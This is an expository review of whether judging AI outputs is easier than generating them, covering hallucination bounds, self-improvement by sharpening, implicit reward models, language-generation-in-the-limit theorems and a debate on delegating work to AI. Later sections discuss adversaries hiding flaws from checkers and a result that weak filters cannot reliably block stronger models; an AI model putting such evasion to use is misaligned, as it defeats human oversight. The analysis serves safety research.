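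As evidence for his law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few of them for comparison, and we can't tell from the existing benchmarks whether verifiability made the difference. His law is also mostly about external checkers such as tests and measurements, which is a separate matter from whether a model can improve by relying on its own judgement.

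### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model could learn from itself even though it cannot create new information, because it may already have information that it rarely uses. Their explanation starts from the fact that a model writes its response one fragment at a time.

Suppose a model begins a response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it has three equally likely continuations, and after B it has only one. The response that begins with B has a 40% probability, and each of the others has 20%. Greedy decoding, a common method that always takes the most probable next fragment, starts with A and so produces one of the less probable responses. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, because it only requires multiplying the probabilities of its fragments, but finding the most probable response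 is NP-hard in the worst case. The asymmetry between checking and finding therefore exists within the model's own probabilities.

*Sharpening* is any process that shifts a model's output toward the responses that the model itself scores highest. The score can be the model's answer to a question about the response's quality, but Huang and colleagues' theorems use the probability of the whole response. In the simplest method, the developer samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one, and trains the model to produce it.

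This works only if the best-scoring response turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*,

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the most probable response)

If that response has a probability of 10% on every prompt, C is 10, and a batch of 50 samples contains it 99.5% of the time. If it has a probability of 1%, C is 100, and the batch contains it only 39% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. The simple method comes close to this limit. C can be enormous for long responses. Huang and colleagues also describe a reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses and does not depend on C, but it requires the model's probabilities to have a suitable structure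 and the best response to be clearly more probable than the runner-up.

Coverage ensures that the model can find its most probable response, but not that this response is correct. In the birthday example at the start, the right date was the model's most probable response, so sharpening would cut the error rate from 60% to zero. On the question about the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 76%, and sharpening would make this error almost certain. For people whose birthdays the model never saw, sharpening makes the model always give the same date instead of spreading its guesses evenly, and the error rate does not change.

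Huang and colleagues tested the assumption on small models such as Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral 7B, and on GPT-3.5, using problems in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many but not all. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, or because the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

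They then trained the models on the selected responses, using four combinations that had looked promising. Accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH dataset, but by only 2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. These gains come from selected cases and were measured at the best point in training, so they show that sharpening can work, but not how much improvement to expect.

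### A model of the training dynamics

If a model's judgement pulls its output up, the improvement should slow down as the output catches up. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a pair of differential equations. They let U_s be the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses, measured as −log of their probability. U_v is the same quantity for responses that the model has selected: it samples several, discards those to which it gives a low score, and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty per fragment. Low values stand for high capability. With G = U_s − U_v for the gap, the equations are

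dU_s/dt = −α · E

dU_v/dt = −β · E

E ≈ k · G − b

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that Sun and colleagues fit to the data. They assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary responses improve faster than selected ones and the gap narrows. The solution is an exponential curve,

U_s(t) ≈ U_s(∞) + A · e^(−k(α−β)t), where A = α/(α−β) · (G₀ − b/k)

G₀ is the gap at the start, and A is the total improvement.

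For example, suppose U_s starts at 50 and U_v at 40, α is twice β, and b is zero. Then A is 20, and both quantities end at 30. The ordinary responses become better than the selected ones were at the start, because selection improves along with the responses it selects from. If β were zero, selection would not improve and U_s would stop at 40, so in this model the ordinary responses can pass the initial level of the selected ones only if β is positive.

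The curves fit well. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, they explain more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds of training. Accuracy also rose, from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. These accuracies were measured on the training problems, though training did not use the answers.

However, the equations are less informative about judgement than the name "verifier" suggests. Because the selection favours low uncertainty, U_v would usually be below U_s even if the model's scores were random. The formula also implies, oddly, that a model that starts out worse can end up better. If U_s starts at 60 instead of 50 in the example above and U_v still starts at 40, U_s ends at 20 instead of 30. The equations are best read as what Sun and colleagues call phenomenological, meaning that they describe the curves without deriving them from how neural networks learn.

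Other work suggests that a model may not have this initial gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024), from which Sun and colleagues take the concept, found gaps below zero for some models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that models can make their answers worse when they correct themselves without outside feedback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but its own feedback was not good enough to extend that improvement to puzzles with six to eight. A model with 1 billion parameters often changed correct solutions into wrong ones.

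### Verifying without being able to generate

Sharpening assumes that the model's probabilities already favour good responses. A different result shows that probabilities can contain excellent judgement even when the model almost never produces a good response. It concerns *reward models*, which score responses so that developers can train or filter a generator. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal activations. An implicit one uses probabilities:

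reward = c · ln(p̂(response) / p_ref(response))

Here c is a positive constant, p̂ is the trained model, and p_ref is usually the same model before this training. The reward therefore measures how much training has raised a response's probability, regardless of how high that probability is.

Implicit reward models often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. Some researchers suspected that this was because an implicit model has to learn to generate good responses in order to recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it can recognise them without learning to generate them. Suppose the probability of every correct response in a starting model is doubled, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. The ratio in the formula is now twice as large for every correct response as for every wrong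 one, so every correct response gets a higher reward than every wrong one. But the total probability of correct responses has at most doubled. If the starting model was right once in a million attempts, the new one is right at most twice in a million. A larger margin between the rewards requires a factor larger than two, but the factor does not depend on how hard the problem is.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles. They created networks of ten points that each contained at least one cycle, and paired a correct cycle with a wrong ordering of the points. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 such pairs to give the correct cycle the higher reward. On 200 new pairs, it did so 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an explicit reward model. The same model produced no correct cycles when asked to generate one for each network.

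The judging task may have been fairly easy. Their networks had about 17 of the 45 possible links, so an ordering drawn at random would lack a link at about six of its ten steps, and a model could reject it from a rough count of the missing links. An ordering with only one missing link would be harder to judge. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn this judgement without learning to generate.

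Judgement of this kind can also be fragile. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Implicit reward models were always right on the original wordings but only about 2% of the time on paraphrases, while explicit ones were always right on both. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, so an implicit reward model depends heavily on the exact words. But implicit reward models matched or beat explicit ones in many tests on a new subject, such as code after training on general chat.

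### How this fits the first view's inequality

A model that judges almost perfectly but generates only errors is consistent with the first view, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate. Better judgement lowers that bound, but the actual error rate can still be high.

We can check this with a network of ten points that has exactly one Hamiltonian cycle. There are 3,628,800 ways to order the points, and 20 of them describe the cycle, since it can start at any point and run in either direction. Suppose that the training text consists of correct orderings, and that a model gives each correct ordering twice the probability of each wrong one, as in Razin and colleagues' proof. Each correct ordering is then above the threshold of 1/|E|, and each wrong one is just below it. The implied judgement is therefore correct for every ordering, and err_iiv is zero. Yet the model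 generates a correct ordering only about once in 90,000 attempts.

The model is extremely miscalibrated. All of the training text is above the threshold, but only about 0.001% of the model's output is, so δ is almost 1. A calibrated model would have to put all of its output above the threshold, where there are no errors.

The implied judgement and the implicit reward can also disagree. Suppose the starting model gives the ordering 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 a probability of 1% for every network. If training slightly lowers this probability for a network in which the ordering is wrong, the implicit reward falls, as it should. But the probability is still thousands of times higher than the threshold, so the implied judgement accepts the ordering. The first view's inequality is about the implied judgement, so a good ranking by implicit reward does not show that err_iiv is low.

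Such a judge can improve output only if some of the candidates are good. Pythia-1B could recognise Hamiltonian cycles, but none of its own attempts was correct, so selecting among them would not have helped. The candidates would have to come from another source, such as a stronger model or a search program.

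## Third view: judging can be harder than generating

The third view is that a generator can produce valid outputs even where no judge can reliably tell valid outputs from errors. Pythia-1B is an example of the reverse, since it learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles that it could not produce. A generator can keep to safe outputs, but a judge has to assess whatever it receives. This view rests on theorems about learning from examples and an informal argument about delegating work to AI.

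### Learning a language from examples

The theorems build on a game that Mark Gold described in 1967. A *language* here is any set of strings, so it can stand for the set of all valid outputs. An adversary and a learner both know a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and shows its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each new string, the learner guesses which candidate is K. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, which is called *identification in the limit*.

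The learner can look up whether a string belongs to a given candidate. But it never sees a string marked as invalid, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. Next-word training similarly supplies examples of text without labelled errors.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives a simple list of candidates. One candidate is the set of all integers. Each of the others contains every integer from some threshold upwards, such as 0 or −7.

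No learner can always identify K in this case. Suppose the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "from 0 upwards", because that is the right answer if the adversary continues like this forever. Once the learner guesses this, the adversary shows −1 and then carries on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards". Then the adversary shows −2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it has failed to identify that threshold. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner has guessed a different set infinitely often.

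In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow identification. Every candidate on the list needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. In this example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in the threshold candidate that starts at its smallest member. Angluin's condition excludes most lists of interest, including the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

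Generating is easy in the same example. A generator that always outputs one more than the largest number shown so far is right every time, whichever candidate is K.

### New valid strings are always possible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this contrast is general in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). For every countable list of infinite languages, there is an algorithm that outputs only new, valid strings from some point on. "Countable" means that the languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all languages that have a finite grammar. The languages must be infinite because the generator would otherwise run out of new strings.

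An obvious method is to generate from the first candidate that fits all the examples, and to move down the list when a new example rules it out. This fails if a candidate before K contains all of K and more, because no example will ever rule that candidate out and the algorithm may produce errors from it forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by preferring smaller candidates. They call a candidate *critical* if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. At step t, the algorithm finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs an unseen string from it.

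This works because only finitely many candidates come before K. Any of them that lacks a string in K drops out when the adversary shows that string. Once all of these are gone, every remaining earlier candidate contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. Any later critical candidate lies inside K. The last critical candidate is therefore K itself or a part of K, and all its strings are valid.

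A computer cannot directly check whether one infinite set lies inside another, so the full algorithm compares the candidates on a finite stretch of strings and extends that stretch as it goes.

The algorithm cannot detect when it has made its last error, and the theorem puts no limit on how long reaching that point takes. For a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved the stronger result that a number of distinct examples fixed in advance is enough for error-free generation. Identification has no such guarantee, even with two candidates. If these are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", a generator can safely output even-length strings from the start, but no fixed number of even-length examples can rule out the first candidate.

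### Detecting errors is as hard as identification

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, adapted Gold's game to test judgement. The adversary now also picks a set G, which represents everything a language model can output. A detector receives the members of K one at a time and can check whether any given string is in G. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether G contains any errors. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

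They illustrate the game with candidates that each consist of the multiples of some number. Suppose K is the even numbers. If G is the multiples of 4, it contains no errors, but if G is the multiples of 3, it contains errors such as 3 and 9.

A detector does exist for this list, although Karbasi and colleagues present the list as having none. The detector can guess that K is the multiples of the smallest number shown so far, and look for outputs that don't fit. If the adversary starts with 12, 8 and 20, the detector guesses "multiples of 8" and wrongly reports that the multiples of 4 contain an error. Once 2 appears, as it eventually will, the guess is correct and stays correct.

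Their main theorem itself is sound: for any countable list of candidates, a detector exists exactly when identification is possible.

An identifier can be turned into a detector by treating its current guess as correct. At step t, the detector checks the first t strings in a fixed ordering of all strings and reports an error if any of them is in G but not in the guessed language. Once the guess has settled on K, the detector raises no false alarms, and if G contains an error, the search eventually reaches it.

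For the other direction, suppose we have a detector. At each step, we take the candidates that fit the examples so far and run a copy of the detector on each one, as if that candidate were the set of a model's outputs. We guess the first candidate in which the detector finds no errors. Candidates that lack some member of K eventually stop fitting the examples. Candidates that contain all of K and more always fit, but the detector eventually finds errors in them. K passes both tests, so the guess settles on K.

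In the threshold example, no detector can succeed. Let G be the set of all integers. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports errors, which it must eventually do because K could be the integers from 0 upwards. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the detector reports errors again, then does the same with −2, and so on. If this goes on forever, K is the set of all integers and G never contained an error, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. A generator can still succeed by always adding one to the largest number shown so far.

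However, the theorem is about verdicts on everything a model can output. A verdict on a single output is much easier to get right in the limit. A judge can call the output invalid until the adversary shows it, because the adversary eventually shows every valid string. This judge would be useless in practice because it rejects every valid output that isn't among its examples. We can get a better judge from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm by accepting only the strings in the last critical candidate. From some point on, this judge accepts infinitely many new valid strings and no invalid ones, although it may reject many other valid strings.

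A judge that may reject valid outputs is therefore no harder to obtain in this setting than a generator. Only a judge that is right about every string requires identification.

### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues also studied a version of the game in which the adversary shows every possible string, valid or not, with a correct label. In this version, a simple detector works for every countable list. It reports that G has no errors until it sees a string in G labelled invalid, and from then on it reports that G has errors. It never raises a false alarm, and if G contains an error, the adversary will eventually show that string with its label.

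Labelled errors are powerful in the threshold example because they rule out candidates that are too large. If the learner is told that −5 is invalid, it knows that K is not the set of all whole numbers and so must have a threshold. The smallest valid number shown will eventually be that threshold.

Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which people mark a model's bad outputs. It does show that labelled errors can provide information that no amount of valid text contains. But their detector essentially depends on someone labelling one of the model's errors, and they leave open how many labels it needs. For arbitrary facts, the labels may help very little. If someone marks 3 July as the wrong birthday for one person, 364 possible dates remain for that person, and the label provides no information about anyone else's birthday.

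### Why this does not contradict the first view

According to the first view, a calibrated model whose probabilities do not separate valid outputs from errors must generate errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator eventually makes no errors, even where identification is impossible. Both can be true partly because their generator does not have to be calibrated. They point out that it may end up generating from an ever thinner part of K.

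In the threshold example, the safe rule never outputs a number below the largest one shown, so it stops producing negative numbers early on, even if K is the set of all whole numbers. If the training text often contained negative numbers, a calibrated model would have to produce them. The safe generator is more like the model that always abstains about people whose birthdays it has not seen, which avoids errors but has a large δ.

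Another reason is that the first view's main examples fall outside the theorem. With an unlimited supply of people, there are uncountably many ways to assign birthdays, so no numbered list can include every possibility. The adversary can wait for the generator to guess an unseen person's birthday, reveal a different date, and repeat this forever, so the generator never stops making errors.

### The trade-off between validity and breadth

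Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm loses *breadth*, the extent to which a generator covers the full range of valid outputs, and they asked whether this loss is unavoidable. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) constructs a list of candidate languages for which no algorithm can both avoid errors and cover the whole language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved a more general result in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). They require that, from some point on, a generator can output all the valid strings it has not yet seen and nothing else. They showed that no generator can do this for any list that does not allow identification, provided that one can compute whether the generator could output a given string. Any model that produces text one fragment at a time meets this condition. Their later paper on characterizations removed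 the condition and showed that full breadth without errors is possible exactly when identification is.

The idea behind the proof is that a generator with full breadth reveals which candidate is K. Its possible outputs, together with the examples, make up exactly K, so anyone who can look up those outputs can identify K. A generator that outputs only a safe part of K doesn't reveal this, because many candidates may contain the same part.

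The theorem concerns which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. A model counts as hallucinating even if it gives an invalid string a probability of one in a trillion. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the generation error rate, unlike the inequality of Kalai and colleagues, but it does support the first view's claim that covering everything valid leads to errors.

Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, *approximate breadth*, where the generator makes no errors but may miss finitely many valid strings. This is sometimes easier to achieve than full breadth. Suppose K is either all positive whole numbers or all of them except one. No finite set of examples can show that no number is missing, so identification is impossible. But a generator can output every unseen number except the smallest. If K lacks a number, that number eventually becomes the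 smallest unseen one, and the generator avoids it. If K lacks none, the generator misses only one valid number at a time.

| Candidates for K | Generate new valid strings | Detect errors from valid examples | Generate with full breadth | Generate with approximate breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of some number | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| All positive whole numbers, or all except one | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
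| All whole numbers, or all from a threshold upwards | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Approximate breadth is impossible in the threshold example because a generator that keeps to a threshold misses infinitely many numbers if K has no threshold. It is also impossible for the regular languages. If the generator must eventually stop changing, as a model does when its training ends, approximate breadth is no easier to achieve than full breadth.

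Labelled errors make detection possible, and they also remove this trade-off. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator given both valid and invalid examples can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable list, so it does not have to stay within a safe subset.

### Allowing some errors

These theorems require errors to stop altogether, a much higher standard than anyone applies to real models. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a generator to make errors forever, as long as the share of its outputs that are errors stays below some limit in the long run.

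For countable lists, this freedom is unnecessary. Kleinberg and Fan Wei had already found an algorithm that, for any such list, makes only finitely many errors and still covers at least half of K. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may present the rest as examples. This result does not contradict the trade-off above, because its measure of breadth counts every string that the generator outputs over an endless run in which it keeps receiving new examples. At any one moment, the generator may still cover only a small part of K.

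With uncountable collections, some generators can succeed only if they are allowed to keep making errors. One example from Panigrahi and colleagues uses an infinite tree in which every node branches in two. The first node holds one string, each node at the second level holds two, each at the third level holds three, and so on. Each language in the collection consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the first node.

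When the adversary shows a string from some node, the other strings in that node are also valid, so the generator can safely output them. Once the adversary has shown all of them, the generator has to guess which branch the path takes, and the adversary can take the other one, so the generator makes one error per node. The first 100 nodes on a path hold 5,050 strings, so the generator makes 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%. The error rate falls towards zero as the nodes get larger, although the generator never stops making errors.

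Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, some collection allows generation at that rate but no lower. The collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers has a rate of 100%. The adversary can always choose a next number larger than everything the generator has output so far, so the generator never produces a valid new number. Whether generation is easy therefore depends heavily on how much structure the valid outputs have.

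### Programs that halt

John Wentworth argues informally against relying on verification being easy. His example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs, but it is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends.

Wentworth thinks people get the intuition that verification is easier than generation from problems in NP. Checking a solution to these problems is easy by definition, so he considers the claim much less impressive than it sounds.

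A participant in the discussion suggested a simpler example using *semiprimes*, numbers that are the product of two primes. We can generate one by multiplying two primes, such as 89 and 97, to get 8,633. Someone who receives only the product must determine whether it has exactly two prime factors, and for very large numbers nobody knows a fast way to do so without factoring. The earlier example of easy checking involved finding the two primes, whereas the task here is to recognise that a number has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the generator also supplies the primes as a certificate.

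The examples use "generate" in a different sense from the usual discussion of NP, where the generator must solve a problem it is given, whereas Wentworth's generator may produce any program that halts. Another participant pointed out that when the problem is fixed and any kind of certificate is allowed, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The halting example is consistent with this, because a generator can write a simple program that halts without solving the halting problem.

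### Rejecting unclear cases

Paul Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to handle every case. Suppose we ask for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches. Measuring it would require very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but we can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if we ask for a program that halts and get one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, we can ask for another.

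This is essentially the judge that accepts only strings from a safe subset. Its true acceptance rate is low across all valid outputs, but this does little harm if the generator can produce clearly valid ones. It does limit the range of outputs, which matters when the best solution to a problem is one the judge cannot verify.

Wentworth answered that asking again looks less promising against an adversary. A checker has to work for any input, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool it, including ones that appear clear when they are not. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. He also thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

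Christiano replied that if errors in papers carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

An adversary may also have more computing power than the checker. Ball and co-authors proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably block harmful use.

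### Claims that a flaw exists and claims that none does

Christiano argues that when checking is hard, it is usually because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. It may be very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that a particular flaw exists. He therefore proposes delegating the search as well, which a second AI system could do, as in Leike's plan.

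He asked for examples of vulnerabilities that remain hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, is the natural place to look. Christiano had looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

Wentworth objected that we would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, because confirming them would also be hard. He regards the lack of known cases as very weak evidence, and points to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though opposing lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. Another participant doubted the comparison, since juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

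Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement partly testable. But the contest entries are weak evidence about AI systems that are better than people at hiding flaws.

Even if every claimed flaw is easy to confirm, it is hard to establish that there are none. One participant noted that a person could keep fixing the flaws an AI system reports without ever having good reason to trust that the code does exactly what it should. The detector with labelled errors has the same limit. A single labelled error proves that a model can hallucinate, but the detector's report of no errors means only that none has been found so far.

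## Whether the bound holds for post-trained models, and whether good judgement guarantees good output

The inequality of Kalai and colleagues holds for every model, including post-trained ones. But it forces errors only when δ is small, and post-training can make δ large.

### How abstention weakens the bound

In the birthday example, 20% of the probability is on people whose birthdays the model never saw. Suppose post-training teaches the model to give "I don't know" a probability of 50% for each of these people, and to spread the other 50% evenly over the dates. Every date is still below the threshold, so err_iiv stays at 10%. Abstentions are above the threshold and make up 10% of the output but none of the training text, so δ is 10%. The lower bound falls from 19.5% to about 9.5%, and the actual error rate falls from 19.9% to 10.0%. Each further percentage point of abstentions in the output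 lowers both by about a point, until the model always abstains about unseen people and makes no errors.

Adding abstentions to the training text would not have the same effect. A calibrated model abstains at about the same rate as its training text, so if half of the questions about unseen people are answered there with "I don't know", the model will abstain about half the time and invent a date for the rest. The model needs to abstain on questions it can't answer, but the abstentions in the text show which questions the writers couldn't answer.

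This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero, which keeps a model from abstaining much more often than its training text does. Post-training has other objectives, so it can let δ grow to reduce errors. In the *Nature* article, they conclude that aligned models should not hallucinate and therefore should be poorly calibrated.

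This is compatible with the common complaint that post-training damages calibration, repeated in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), because that paper uses "calibration" in a different sense. There it means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while δ compares the model's output with its training text. A model that said "I don't know" exactly when it would otherwise be wrong could have a large δ, and its users would still know when to trust it.

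A large δ removes the guarantee of errors, but a model with a large δ can still be wrong nearly every time, as it is when it always gives the same date for an unseen person. If abstention is not an option, the multiple-choice bound from the first view still applies, since it does not involve δ. In the version that Kalai and colleagues prove in their supplement, a model's error rate with C options is at least 2 · (1 − 1/C) times its own misclassification rate at some threshold. Suppose a model always answers 3 July for someone born on another day. Any threshold below 1 accepts 3 July and rejects the other 364 dates, so the classifier misjudges the right date and one of the 364 wrong dates. Its misclassification rate is ½ · (1 + 1/364), and with C = 365 the bound is exactly 100%. Miscalibration therefore reduces errors only if it moves probability to a valid response, and when the model cannot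 know a fact, the only valid response it can reliably give is an abstention.

### Why post-trained models still guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. When models are scored on accuracy, an abstention gets zero, the same as an error, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

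Kalai and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA shows that a change in instructions alone can more than triple a model's error rate. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When it was told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave before, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

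A model can abstain from every question without any judgement, but a useful model has to tell the questions it can answer from those it cannot. The better a post-trained model is at this, the fewer right answers it must give up to avoid a given number of errors. The judgement is sometimes easy, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline every question in that language. A model that knows some Māori has to estimate its confidence each time.

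### Two answers compared by the same model

The main experiment in the *Nature* article tested a simple way to make models abstain. Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, independently, then received the question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If it judged them consistent, the procedure returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

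| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after comparison | Wrong, after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are differences between two rounded scores that Kalai and colleagues report, so they may be off by a point. Errors fell by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, while accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points. The remaining answers were also more reliable. Of the answers GPT-5 gave, 47% were wrong before the comparison and about 25% after it.

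The comparison can work even if the model doesn't know which answer is right. If a model guesses evenly among 365 dates, its two answers will match only once in 365 attempts on average, so the comparison would cut its error rate from 99.7% to about 0.3%. The comparison is therefore well suited to the errors that the birthday theorem predicts, but it can't catch a wrong date that the model gives every time. The wrong answers left in the table, on 9% to 20% of the questions, are cases where the model repeated its mistake or wrongly judged two different answers to be consistent.

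A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the comparison, because accuracy fell for all four models. Kalai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the scoring rule written into each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L · (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. The questions used an equivalent rule, which gave L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

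With a penalty of 1, the comparison raised the average score of every model:

| Model | Score, single answer | Score, after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points for all four models. The comparison also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models scored below zero at these penalties, worse than if they had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above that level. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

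These results are not a fair ranking of the four models, because the questions were short and factual and the models ran on default settings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be for them. Still, the experiment shows that developers can greatly reduce a post-trained model's errors without giving it new knowledge.

### How much current models guess

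Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a firm that evaluates AI models, measures this with what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate measures what the model does in those cases, not its generation error rate. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

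Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly two thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly, but it made more than four times as many errors.

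A low hallucination rate does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. Carbon's result is more informative, since the model answered most questions correctly and still rarely guessed wrong. A lower rate also does not require lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Those two figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with those for Gemini and Claude.

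### A good judge that is wrong half the time

Whether or not poor judgement forces errors, good implied judgement does not prevent them, even when δ is zero.

Suppose the only question is someone's birthday, and the training text always gives the right date. A model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right date and 0.5 to one wrong date. Both probabilities are far above the threshold of 1/364, so the implied judgement accepts both dates and rejects the other 363.

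The model's only mistake is to accept one wrong date as valid. In the Is-It-Valid problem, each wrong date has a weight of 1/(2 · 364), so err_iiv is 1/728, or about 0.14%. All of the model's output and all of the training text are above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower bound is 2 · 0.14% − 0.55%, which is below zero even though half of the model's outputs are wrong.

A stricter test of calibration would not detect this. For any threshold, either both of the model's dates are above it or neither is, so the dates above it make up the same share of the output as of the training text.

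As in the earlier birthday example, the test draws its errors uniformly but the model does not, so a judge can correctly classify almost every possible error yet misclassify the only one the model makes. If the test drew its errors from the model's output, the misclassification rate would be 50%.

The rows below show when the bound becomes informative as the right date shares the probability equally with more wrong dates. In every row, δ is zero.

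| Wrong dates that share the probability | err_iiv | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | below zero | 50% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 90% |
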